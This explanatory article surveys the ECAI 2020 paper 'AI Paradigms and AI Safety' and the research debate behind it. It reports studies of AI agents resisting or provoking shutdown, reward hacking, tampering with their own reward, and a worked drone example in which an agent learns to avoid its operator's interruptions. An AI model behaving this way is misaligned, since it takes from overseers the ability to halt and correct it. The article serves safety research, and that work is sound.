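# "AI Paradigms and AI Safety" (ECAI 2020): a map of safety research by type of AI system and technique

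## The worry behind the paper: safety research tied to one kind of AI, 2016 to 2018

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020) is a paper about research on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems can cause harm or escape correction and how to prevent it. José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Shahar Avin, Jess Whittlestone and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented it at the 24th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They observed that researchers often analyse one safety issue, such as whether an operator can interrupt a system, under one AI paradigm, such as reinforcement learning. They asked whether safety researchers were covering the right combinations of issue and paradigm, and whether the work would anticipate more capable systems.

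### Reinforcement learning, interruptibility and "paradigm"

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system, which researchers call an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without being shown the right action. In supervised learning, the developer supplies examples with correct answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and the system adjusts until its answers match.

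A system is interruptible if an operator can halt it while it is running. Most software only needs a switch for this. But interrupting an agent that learns from reward usually reduces its reward, so training can favour behaviour that makes interruptions rarer. Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not solve this. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, summarises a result by Soares and colleagues about a system with a shutdown button. If the system's objective gives shutdown too low a value, the system will resist it. If the value is too high, the system has an incentive to make its overseers press the button. If the value leaves the system indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

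Much also depends on the learning algorithm. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's behaviour with some other fixed behaviour, and in 2016 they showed that two textbook methods react differently. Both methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

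r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward r just received plus the value of the best action available in the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ. It makes no difference which action the agent takes next. Sarsa, the other method, moves its estimate towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really does take next. When an interruption dictates that action, the interruption enters Sarsa's estimate and stays out of Q-learning's. Q-learning therefore ignores interruptions and ordinary Sarsa does not, though a modified "Safe Sarsa" does. A finding about interruptibility can fail to carry over even between two neighbouring algorithms.

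A paradigm usually means the dominant way of thinking or working in a field at a given time. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word in a stronger sense, in which a change of paradigm leaves scientists without common standards for comparing the old theories with the new. To follow the debate of 2018, readers need only a weaker, technological sense, meaning the tools and procedures engineers currently use to build systems. This sense is still broad, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later divided it into artefacts (kinds of system) and techniques (methods of building them).

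### The assumption in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

According to Burden et al., most work on the dangers of advanced AI before about 2014 was theoretical. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off from 2012 and gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, and experiments followed.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued for working this way. They thought scenarios about superintelligence led to needlessly speculative discussion, and they proposed five problems that researchers could test right away. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. It may knock over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, with few chances to ask a human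 (scalable oversight). It should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration). Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses only reinforcement learning agents and supervised learning systems. It justifies this choice in one sentence, saying that these are not the only possible paradigms but are enough to illustrate the problems, and that "similar issues are likely to arise for other kinds of AI systems."

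The claim is qualified with "likely" and covers only issues, not whether solutions will carry over. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives no argument for it, and says a little earlier in the same section that some of its problems make sense only in reinforcement learning. Safe exploration looks like one of these, since a system that does not learn by trying out actions does not explore. The paper does argue for transfer between tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a side-effect penalty learned by one might work for the other. That is plausible, but it does not help with a system that has no reward from which to subtract the penalty.

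Amodei and colleagues' case for urgency depends less on the technique. They named three trends that make accidents more worrying: the promise of reinforcement learning, the growing complexity of agents and their environments, and growing autonomy. Only the first concerns a method of building AI. The other two would still be a worry if the systems were built with a quite different method.

Others put the link to future systems more cautiously. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called it "plausible" that future general AI would share many qualities with present-day machine learning. The talk's research programme addressed the case where it does.

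Experimental work had the same basis. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small reinforcement learning environments, each posing one safety problem, such as safe interruptibility. Each environment has a performance function that the agent never sees, so an agent can collect plenty of reward and still fail the researchers' test. The researchers admitted that the environments were highly abstract, but defended them as minimal checks because an algorithm that misbehaves in a toy world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real one. They also said that they had chosen the problems with very powerful agents in mind. Their defence is sound for algorithms that can be run in the toy world, but it applies to powerful agents only if those agents also learn from reward in an environment.

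### Gauthier's paradigmatic gap

Jon Gauthier, a machine learning researcher, challenged this step from present to future systems in a post on the blog foldl on 21 June 2018. The post criticized what Gauthier called mid-term safety work, which is research on systems more powerful and more widespread than today's but short of superintelligence. This category includes both the five problems of Amodei and colleagues and the gridworlds. The argument has four premises.

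1. Mid-term work owes much of its claimed value to later use. Researchers study reward specification or side effects in current systems because they expect the solutions to help against the gravest long-term risks.
2. Researchers state these problems and solutions in the terms of the current paradigm, with its rewards, its discrete tasks and its training phase before deployment.
3. That paradigm may change before the long-term risks become real.
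4. If it changes, some of today's problems may disappear, and today's solutions may fail even for the problems that remain.

Gauthier concluded that anyone who bets on present-day safety work should ask how long the current paradigm will last, and weigh the work accordingly. The post quoted Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, as an example of the belief it criticized. Christiano had written in 2016 that people might build general AI without new ideas about how intelligence works, and that they would most likely train it by reinforcement learning.

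The historical example is the city horse. In the 1890s New York had more than a hundred thousand horses, and their dung, urine and carcasses threatened public health. Flies bred in the waste and spread typhoid. Businesses responded with crossing sweepers, carcass factories and carting services. A planner would have seen two options, fewer horses or better waste removal. Gauthier admits that waste removal would have looked like the right bet, because a growing city could not do without horses. When cars replaced horses, the waste problem disappeared, and exhaust fumes and drunk drivers became new problems. Collisions were a danger in both eras, but according to Gauthier the remedies of the horse era look nothing like airbags and stop lights.

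The waste and the collisions illustrate the two halves of the fourth premise. Gauthier suggests that the "waste" of AI safety may be scalable reward specification, the problem of telling a system what to pursue without checking its every step. This problem seemed critical in 2018, but it matters only if future systems still learn from rewards in roughly the current way.

An analogy of this kind can show that a paradigm change is possible, but not how probable it is. Gauthier's post lists features of machine learning that might disappear and predicts that most of them will be obsolete within decades, though Gauthier calls this only an intuition in a footnote. Gauthier left open whether past upheavals justify expecting another. Several reviewers of the draft objected that safety research might survive a paradigm shift. Gauthier accepted this for the most philosophical parts of the field but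 remained unconvinced about the mid-term work.

### The reply by Krakovna and Leike

Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike discussed the challenge that autumn in a session at the EA Global conference in London. Both had a stake in the debate, since they worked at DeepMind and had co-written *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Gauthier had quoted as an example of the flawed reasoning. In November, Leike and colleagues published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda within the reinforcement learning framework. Its first stated assumption is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.

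Krakovna and Leike replied that someone in the horse era could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts for carriages, and that all of these would have served cars as well. Leike added that a planner could have imagined extremely fast horses and arrived at highways closed to pedestrians. The same planner might have worried needlessly about what high speed does to the human body, but that seemed to Krakovna and Leike an acceptable drawback of thinking ahead. Their reply only partly answers Gauthier, who described what people in the 1890s did about collisions, not what they could have done had they asked the right question. The reply is encouraging about collisions but doesn't address the work of carting away dung.

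They then rated each assumption on Gauthier's list from 1 to 10, once for how much safety work based on machine learning relies on it and once for how likely it is to hold for general AI. Based on their comments, the list divides roughly as follows.

| Assumption | What it means | Krakovna and Leike's view |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | An agent acts in an environment and receives a reward signal | Strong reliance; they would be very surprised if general AI worked outside this framework |
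| Discrete action spaces | The agent chooses from a list of separate moves | Strong reliance, without a strong expectation that it will hold |
| Train/test regime; Markov decision processes; stationarity | Training comes before use; the next state depends only on the present state and action; the source of the data does not change | Useful for prototypes of safety methods, and not hard to generalise from |
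| Gradient-based learning; parametric models | Learning adjusts a fixed set of numbers in small steps | Much safety work concerns the choice of objective and does not depend on these |
| Actions with effects specified in advance | The designer fixes what each action does | They read it as a fixed set of actions to which the agent cannot add, and were unsure of the reading |
| Discrete tasks or objectives | The system optimises one defined thing | They disagreed about the reliance, probably because they understood the phrase differently |
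| Probabilistic inference | The system reasons with probabilities | They were not sure what the alternative could be |

Discrete action spaces stood out as the only feature that safety research relied on heavily but that there was real doubt general AI would have. An agent in a gridworld picks from a few moves, while an agent driving a car can turn the steering wheel to any angle. If general AI chooses from a continuous range of actions, methods that researchers developed for discrete actions may not fit. Krakovna was not very worried about this because she expected someone to find effective ways to divide a continuous range of actions into discrete ones.

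The first row matters more, and much of it depends on how reinforcement learning is defined. Krakovna and Leike took it to cover any agent that interacts with an environment and gets some sort of reward signal, including evolutionary methods. A framework that broad may well survive, but the broader it is, the less its survival guarantees that any particular result will still hold. For example, Q-learning and Sarsa both fit within it, yet they treat interruptions in opposite ways.

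The audience added another assumption, that a clear boundary separates the agent from its environment. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, summarised the work on "embedded agency", which drops this boundary and treats the agent as part of the world it acts in. Krakovna thought that safety work relied heavily on this assumption and that it was moderately likely to hold, which makes it a second weak point alongside the assumption of discrete actions. Another participant argued for continuity in general, because if many routes lead to general AI, the ones with the most money and effort behind them are the most likely to get there first. This argument favours the methods of 2018 only for as long as the money stays with them, and heavy investment does not prevent a technology from being replaced, as horse transport was after 1890.

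By the end of 2018, the question was still a matter of judgement. Krakovna and Leike described their ratings as quick and intuitive, and agreement between two co-authors at one laboratory is weak evidence about the future of AI. A contributor to Shah's newsletter noted that most of the views came without explanations, and encouraged other safety researchers to repeat the exercise and find the cruxes behind their disagreements. One obstacle, seen in the dispute over "discrete tasks", was that the two had different agents in mind. Krakovna was thinking of an agent trained from scratch for a specific task, and Leike of an agent with any objective, even one as broad as maximising human approval.

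Gauthier had also asked how closely each risk and each line of research depends on the current paradigm. The ratings could not show this because they scored safety work as a whole. Distributional shift, for example, can affect any system that learns from data, while safe exploration is relevant only to agents that explore. Separating such cases required working out which properties of AI systems matter for safety. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a 2019 paper that shares authors with the 2020 one, began that work.

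## The authors' 2019 survey of characteristics that affect safety

Four of the 2020 paper's five authors, all except Whittlestone, had already written *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. They presented it in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 at SafeAI, a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It is listed among the candidates for best paper on *SafeAI 2019*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where two of them worked. The paper surveys properties of AI systems that may affect their safety, such as whether a system can modify itself. The four wanted to find out what less fashionable kinds of AI mean for safety, and to show developers that a design choice can remove or reduce a danger.

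Part of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. In July 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced ten grants from money that Elon Musk had donated. One of them, for $220,000, went to Hernández-Orallo. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes the project, which started from the idea that benefits and risks take very different forms under different paradigms, such as reinforcement learning, oracles (systems that only answer questions) and brain-inspired AI. The researchers planned to study all of these in terms of generality, roughly the breadth of what a system can do. They asked, for instance, how to trade generality against capability safely.

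### Ten characteristics already known to matter

One part of the survey lists ten characteristics that earlier research had linked to some danger. This part covers failures in a system's design, specification or behaviour, but not the misuse of a system that works correctly.

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Internal to the system | How well people can understand its goals and behaviour; persistence; a model of itself; a disposition to modify itself |
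| Effect of the environment on the system | Adaptation through feedback; access to its own code or reward system; access to its input and output channels; the operator's ability to intervene |
| Effect of the system on the environment | Embodiment, such as a robotic hand or access to a car's steering; a role in preventing harm, for instance in a power grid |

Persistence means that a system runs for long periods without a reset, which helps it detect slow patterns. The system also has more time to drift from its specification, meet conditions unlike those of its training, suffer a broken component or carry out a long-term strategy that its operator has overlooked. An hour-long test could miss all of these problems.

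Access to the reward system is a danger because an agent that can alter the software or hardware computing its reward may get more reward that way than by doing its task. Textbook diagrams simply show the reward arriving from outside the agent. For systems that learn without a reward, the same characteristic covers changes to their own code. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* that switches off its vision belongs under access to input channels, since it changes what it sees and not the reward mechanism.

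The operator's ability to intervene includes halting a system, modifying it and updating its goals. The four authors ask whether the operator can change the system during use, whether it fails safely after an emergency stop, and whether its goals at least do not conflict with the intervention. Orseau and Armstrong's work on Q-learning and Sarsa addresses only the conflict between learning and intervention. It does not address the safety of an emergency stop, such as when a driverless car halts as instructed in the middle of a motorway and may cause a crash.

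Some of the ten entries are better supported than others. A machine with a heavy arm can obviously hurt someone. The idea that any long-term planner in a sufficiently open environment may become disposed to modify itself is much more speculative, and the survey supports its discussion of self-modification with a theoretical paper from 2008. The authors allow for this difference by calling the characteristics "known, or strongly suspected" to matter.

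### Eight families of further characteristics

For the other, broader part of the survey, the four authors collected properties from machine learning, safety engineering and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things). They included only properties that could causally affect safety. A system's price, for example, might correlate with its safety but does not cause it.

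| Family | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Whether information flows in, out or both, and when | A program that only produces text may still influence its reader |
| Computation | Whether the system can be made to calculate any computable function | A planner enters an endless loop and takes up ever more resources |
| Integration | What the system needs from outside, and how closely it is tied to people and other machines | A system fails when it loses its GPS signal |
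| Anticipation | Whether the system can model the world, its own body, other agents or its own mind | A robot cannot foresee the effect of swinging its arm |
| Supervision | How complete, detailed and frequent the correction is | A diagnostic assistant without formal feedback still picks some up from the cases it receives |
| Modification | What others can change in the system, and what it can change in itself | A late change before release makes earlier testing worthless |
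| Motivation | What the system pursues, who can change it and how far ahead it looks | Random exploration leads into dangerous territory |
| Achievement | Whether the system accomplishes the task people set, whatever it pursues internally | A vacuum cleaner's owners disagree about what counts as clean |

The survey uses the example of a maze to distinguish motivation, achievement and supervision, which are easy to confuse. The system's own goal may be to get out as soon as possible, while a competition scores it on how rarely it steps on the same square twice. A supervisor, meanwhile, gives hints about the shortest route. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The four authors trace many safety problems to a mismatch between the system's internal goal and the task people gave it.

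### Interaction and the assumption of turns

The interaction family covers whether a system has inputs, outputs, both or neither, and the survey describes risks even in systems that lack one or both. A system with neither, such as a closed simulation of artificial life, might evolve creatures that break out or suffer. Among systems with only outputs, a prime number generator can give wrong answers, and an automated philosopher could produce convincing arguments for suicide. A system with only inputs, such as one that watches television, might work out that it lives in a simulation and seek access to the outside. Some of these cases are far-fetched, and the survey gives no probabilities, but they make it hard to assume that cutting a system off, which researchers call "boxing", makes it safe.

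Most AI systems have both inputs and outputs, and for these the survey distinguishes four kinds of timing:

- Alternating: the two sides take turns, however long each turn lasts, as in chess without a clock.
- Synchronous: they exchange information at regular intervals, say every five milliseconds, so a slow computation can be a failure.
- Asynchronous and reactive: each side waits for the other to finish, like two people talking over a radio.
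- Asynchronous and proactive: either side can act at any moment.

The four authors observe that most safety research on reinforcement learning considers only the alternating case. Animals live in the proactive one, and robots probably will too. The survey gives no count of papers to support its claim about the research, but the claim fits the gridworlds of 2017 and the update rules for Q-learning and Sarsa, in which one action leads to one reward and one new state, and the environment doesn't change while the agent decides.

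When the environment keeps changing while an agent decides what to do, a stop command can arrive halfway through a movement, and even a second of inaction has consequences. Timing also makes a new kind of reward hacking possible. The survey cites earlier work by Hernández-Orallo on agents that vary their timing to collect more reward without performing better. Suppose a researcher scores an agent by its average reward per action over an hour. After a lucky start, the agent could stop acting and keep its high average, a strategy that results about turn-taking agents don't address.

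Existing proposals for making oracles safe limit how much information an oracle gives out, or cut the link between its answers and its reward. The four authors pointed out that limits on how often an oracle exchanges information remained unexplored. They also warned that restricted channels "may appear safer" without being safer.

### An illustration: the home assistant

The survey mentions digital assistants in passing but does not apply the whole scheme to one. Alexa+, Amazon's home assistant built on large language models, can serve as an example. Amazon (2025) describes its features in a product announcement, updated in July 2026.

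A basic voice assistant waits for a command, so its interaction is reactive. Alexa+ is also proactive because it can speak without being asked, for example to suggest leaving early because of traffic. As for integration, Alexa+ works with tens of thousands of services and devices and depends on Amazon's computers. During the cloud failure of October 2025, users reported that their Alexa speakers had stopped working (OPB, *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, 2025). Such a failure is dangerous for someone who relies on the speaker to call for help, rather than just to play music.

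The assistant is designed to need little supervision. In Amazon's own example, it finds a repairer for a broken oven, books the visit and reports back without needing the user to supervise, so the user sees the result but not the steps. Modification continues after release because the assistant stores details of purchases, diets and documents. This data can change its behaviour even if nobody changes its code, and tests before release can't cover everything households will later tell it.

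Under motivation, the survey covers what orders a digital assistant can take, and from whom. Users can forward emails to Alexa+ for it to act on, so it may receive a stranger's words along with its owner's instructions. Achievement depends on who is judging. The survey notes that a user wants an assistant to make life easier while the company wants revenue, and these goals are not always compatible. Alexa+ is also a shopping assistant, so a suggestion to buy something may serve both goals or only one.

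A translation program, which the grant project contrasts with a home assistant, would have a much simpler profile. It runs only when given a text, does one job and doesn't need memory. Yet both products could run on the same kind of language model. The differences come from what each system does and where people use it, so an analysis based only on technique would miss them.

### Generality, capability and control as quantities

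A profile of this kind does not show how dangerous a system is. The four authors did not claim their list was exhaustive, and they acknowledged that it did not fully cover performance, autonomy or generality. These omissions are large, because an incompetent assistant and a highly capable one could receive nearly the same profile, and generality was the central concept of the grant project.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) took up part of this work under the same grant in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, which they presented at the next SafeAI workshop, in New York on 7 February 2020. They argued that talk of "intelligence" mixes up three quantities: capability, generality and control. They used "control" to mean how reliable and deliberate an agent's own behaviour is, not how well humans control the agent.

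The first two, capability and generality, come from an agent characteristic curve, which plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Unlike an average score, it does not fall when a tester adds problems that the agent cannot solve. Generality is the steepness of the curve's drop. If two agents have the same capability, the one with the steeper drop solves nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it, while the other fails at some easy tasks and succeeds at some hard ones.

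Burden and Hernández-Orallo worked out the definitions for a small grid in which an agent has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some squares are pits from which it cannot escape. They defined the difficulty of a grid μ as

difficulty(μ) = 1 − P(an agent moving at random reaches the goal).

An agent that succeeds only when the goal is near is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is specialised. For an agent π, control in a grid is

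c(π, μ) = Hmax − H(μ, π),

where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the squares the agent visits and Hmax is its greatest possible value. An agent's overall control is the average of c over the grids where it succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some chosen threshold δ. Its risk is the probability of falling into a pit, averaged over all grids.

Capability, generality and control can each increase or reduce risk. A very incompetent system is dangerous because it fails at its job, though people can foresee this. A very capable one may find solutions that nobody anticipated. Greater generality means more kinds of behaviour to check, but it also reassures users that an assistant will manage all the easy tasks. More control makes an agent more predictable, which helps if its goals are safe, but an agent with too much control over its environment can restrict everyone else's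 freedom.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more control means less risk in the grid, because an agent that strays less from a successful path meets fewer pits. Their argument doesn't fully establish this. Falling into a pit always means failure, so in any grid where the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it falls with a probability of at most δ, however much control it has. The measure of control leaves out the other grids, where most of the risk may lie.

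*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, followed the survey with experiments in SafeLife, a set of grid environments where patterns of cells live and die by fixed rules. Agents had to build patterns in marked places and then reach an exit. The researchers measured damage to existing green cells as a side effect but did not penalize agents for it. They trained agents with two reinforcement learning algorithms for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and tested each agent on 13,000 episodes.

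With the longest training, the weaker algorithm's pass rate rose from 4% to 30% of episodes, while its side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. The stronger algorithm's pass rate rose only from 68% to 71%, but its side-effect score fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Capability alone therefore predicted safety poorly. The stronger algorithm did the most damage in episodes where it earned a medium reward, perhaps because it had only partly learned the task.

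Researchers have since drawn similar curves for language models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct an ability of 4.3 on a 0-to-5 scale of natural science knowledge. This means the model has a 50% chance of success on a task that demands that level of knowledge, provided the task's other demands are lower.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo did not measure autonomy, but others have developed scales for it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy from 0 to 5, adapting the levels used for self-driving cars. They also grade an agent's goals, generality and power to affect its environment, and note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*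 (2026) treats systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence as the hardest to control. A robotic lawn mower, by contrast, is highly autonomous but easy to control. The 2019 survey largely left these features aside.

### The mapping left for later work

The survey also left undone the task of mapping safety challenges against AI paradigms, which no single measurement could complete. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues had divided the challenges into specification (making a system's behaviour match its operator's intentions), robustness (keeping it safe under disturbance) and assurance (understanding and controlling it in operation). The four authors offered their characteristics as a complement to this classification, and thought that almost all of these characteristics mattered for all three areas.

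That overlap made the mapping harder, since a single characteristic can be linked to several kinds of problem. The four authors wanted later research to establish which characteristics the systems of each paradigm have, and then whether a given safety challenge takes the same form in every paradigm. This would test the assumption in *Concrete Problems* that similar issues would arise for other kinds of AI.

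## The 2020 paper: artefacts, techniques and where safety research is concentrated

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, by the survey's four authors and Jess Whittlestone, examines how safety research is spread over the paradigms. The account below is based on the 2020 paper's abstract, which gives the conclusions but not the lists of categories or the counts.

The paper divides paradigms into artefacts, which are defined by what a system is and does, and techniques, which are ways of building one. A driverless car is an artefact, and reinforcement learning is a technique. Earlier usage had mixed the two. The grant project at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had listed reinforcement learning and oracles together as paradigms, although an oracle is a kind of system and a developer could train one by reinforcement learning.

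### One safety issue, two artefacts and two techniques

Interruptibility shows why the division matters. The example below is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

Suppose one company uses reinforcement learning to train a delivery drone and another uses it to train a program that recommends films. Interruptions can reduce the reward of both systems and so affect what they learn, but the immediate consequences of stopping them are very different. If the operator stops the recommender, the website can show everyone the same default list. A drone whose motors are cut in flight falls and could hit someone, so it also needs a safe way to land. With a swarm of drones, there may be no single machine to switch off. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* mentions that swarms are less controllable than centralised systems, although people often claim they are more robust.

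The next example uses the same drone with a different technique, an algorithm such as Sarsa, which includes interruptions in its estimates. A delivery earns 10 points by a short route and 8 by a longer one. On the short route the drone is within range of the operator, who orders it home on one flight in four, and it then earns nothing. The short route therefore earns an average of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, so the algorithm will come to prefer the long route, where nobody can call the drone back, even though its developers never told it to avoid the operator.

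A drone with a conventional route planner need not develop this habit. If the planner looks for the quickest way on a map that doesn't show interruptions, it always chooses the short route, however often the operator steps in. But if an engineer added the frequency of interruptions to the map and had the planner maximise expected points, it would compare 7.5 with 8 and avoid the operator from its first flight. The 2019 survey makes a similar distinction between model-free systems, which choose actions that past experience has reinforced, and model-based systems, which simulate the results of their actions before choosing.

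The artefact thus determines much of what happens after a halt, and the technique determines how a system could come to avoid one. Making a film recommender interruptible does not solve the drone's landing problem, and a fix for Sarsa does not help with a planner that foresees interruptions.

Developers build the same kind of system with different techniques. Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues (2018), in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Atari arcade games, which programs could play fairly well after training by deep reinforcement learning, evolutionary programming or neuroevolution, which evolves neural networks through variation and selection. They wanted to know what counts as AI, and which paradigm was most important at the moment seemed irrelevant to that question. But the paradigm matters for safety, because a program that no longer changes once evolution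 has produced it cannot learn from interruptions during use, though interruptions during its evolution may already have favoured variants that avoid them.

### The archive and the 2018 study

"AI Paradigms and AI Safety" (2020) uses research and media documents from AI Topics, an archive kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to show where safety research was concentrated. The archive holds news, blog entries, conference papers and journal articles, which a program called NewsFinder collects automatically.

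Three of the five, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already worked with the archive for the *Facets* study, which set out to track how AI had changed over about fifty years. The study shows how this kind of analysis works, though the 2020 paper may have used a different method. The researchers chose about 30 techniques, 20 applications and 30 tasks as categories, and linked each to a set of tags, strings of letters that may occur in a document's title, abstract or topic labels. They then counted the matching documents for each year and converted the counts to percentages. With raw counts, the archive's growth would make nearly every subject appear to be on the rise.

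As a check, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also divided AI into twelve broad areas and compared the archive with the papers that two large AI conferences accepted between 1997 and 2017. Judging by eye, they found the two sources "rather consistent". Machine learning was the only area with a clear rise in both, while heuristic search and knowledge representation declined. Cognitive modelling peaked in the 1990s, planning around 2000 and multi-agent systems around 2010. The agreement is reassuring, but the archive includes conference papers, so the two sources may not be fully independent.

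The study also suggests that techniques and uses should be counted separately, because they change at different speeds. Coverage of machine learning techniques grew roughly four- or fivefold over the fifty years. Coverage of application areas changed less, with slight trends for health and personal assistants. Individual tasks could fade quickly. Chess, for example, was prominent in the 1980s and 1990s but declined after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

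In 2018 these researchers used the word "paradigm" differently, to mean the mathematical approach behind a method, which could be discrete (as in logic), continuous (as in gradient descent) or probabilistic. The later division into artefacts and techniques is closer to what they called the functionality of AI, where they contrasted the processes by which systems "think" with the tasks and applications in which those systems "act".

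Safety appeared in the 2018 study only as part of a category that also included security and privacy. That category's share rose, which the researchers linked to public concern and new regulation, such as the European Union's data protection law. A newspaper article about data protection and a technical paper about shutdown buttons could therefore count towards the same category. Finding out which safety issues researchers study in which systems requires much finer categories.

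Journalists usually write about products and events, such as a crash involving a driverless car, while researchers tend to name their methods. Media documents are therefore likely to contain more information about artefacts, and research documents more about techniques. One accident can also lead to hundreds of articles without any new research, so counting both kinds of document together could make public alarm look like scientific attention.

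### The two findings and the recommendation

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that safety research was "heavily weighted towards certain research paradigms" and "not sufficiently anticipatory", meaning that it did too little to prepare for kinds of system that were uncommon or that nobody had yet built.

Document counts can support the conclusion about concentration fairly directly. The conclusion about anticipation is harder to establish because it concerns time. One way to test it would be to look for a delay. Suppose that documents about home assistants multiplied from 2012, but documents about their safety appeared only from 2017. Safety researchers would then have reacted to the product rather than anticipated it. Showing this would require no forecast, but claiming that safety researchers are now overlooking future systems requires some idea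 of what those systems will be.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warned readers not to use their plots of past counts for forecasting, since some trends peak and others are cyclic. They thought the counts could instead show where to support less popular but important areas, so that the field is ready if the dominant paradigm shifts or stops making progress. In their view, the governance of a field tends to reinforce whatever is already dominant, and people even mistake deep learning for all of machine learning and machine learning for all of AI.

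This suggests a response to Gauthier. Someone who cannot estimate how long the current paradigm will last can still spread the work over several paradigms as insurance. Some of the effort will then go to methods that never become important. Somebody also has to decide which unpopular areas deserve support, and counting documents isn't enough to decide that.

"AI Paradigms and AI Safety" recommends that safety researchers be more explicit about which artefacts and techniques an issue may apply to, so that the field can identify gaps and cover a broader range of issues. The five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could be described this way. Safe exploration concerns any technique in which a system learns by trying out actions, and it is most serious in artefacts that can do physical damage. Negative side effects can occur with almost any technique, provided that the artefact acts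 on its surroundings.

Such statements would take a few lines and would help readers distinguish combinations that nobody has examined from those in which the issue cannot arise. But an author can easily write that a problem "may apply" to every kind of AI. Authors would be more informative if they separated the systems in which they had tested an idea from those in which they only expected it to hold.

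### From few documents to neglect

A technique's share of safety research means little without a comparison. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary methods | All techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI documents | 2,000 (20%) | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 |
| Safety documents | 300 (60%) | 10 (2%) | 500 |
| Proportion of the technique's documents that concern safety | 15% | 1% | 5% |

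Reinforcement learning accounts for 20% of all documents and 60% of those on safety, so its representation ratio is 60/20 = 3. For evolutionary methods the ratio is 2/10 = 0.2. The last row of the table leads to the same result by another route, because for any technique t

(share of t among safety documents) / (share of t among all documents) = (proportion of t's documents on safety) / (proportion of all documents on safety).

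This gives 15/5 = 3 for reinforcement learning and 1/5 = 0.2 for evolutionary methods, so a document about reinforcement learning is fifteen times as likely to concern safety as one about evolutionary methods. If reinforcement learning had made up 60% of all AI documents, its ratio would have been 1, and its large share of safety research would have matched its share of AI research overall.

The comparison between safety research and AI research also has to cover the same years. MIT Technology Review tracked the words in 16,625 abstracts from the AI section of a preprint archive, up to November 2018. It found a shift towards machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rise in neural networks from the early 2010s, and growth in reinforcement learning. Safety researchers who favoured reinforcement learning in 2018 were therefore partly following a trend across AI. Comparing their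 work with the average of the past fifty years of AI research would make them seem more one-sided than they were.

Even a correct ratio of 0.2 does not prove neglect, because the technique may be less dangerous. An expert system that applies fixed rules has no reward to tamper with and does not explore, so several of the best-known safety issues hardly apply to it. If evolutionary methods were responsible for 2% of the expected harm from AI, 2% of the safety research might be about right, whatever their share of AI in general. Likewise, 60% of the safety research might be too little for a technique that caused most of the harm.

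Searches for the word "safety" can also miss relevant research that uses other terms. The 2019 survey discusses planners that enter an endless loop and describes this as a recurrent issue in software verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Specialists in verification may never use the term "AI safety". Similarly, the list of papers accepted at ECAI 2020, where Hernández-Orallo and colleagues presented their paper, includes work on verifying and monitoring neural networks and on how robots can learn normative behaviour (*Main conference*, 2020). None of these papers has the word "safety" in its title, although a search of the abstracts might find some of them.

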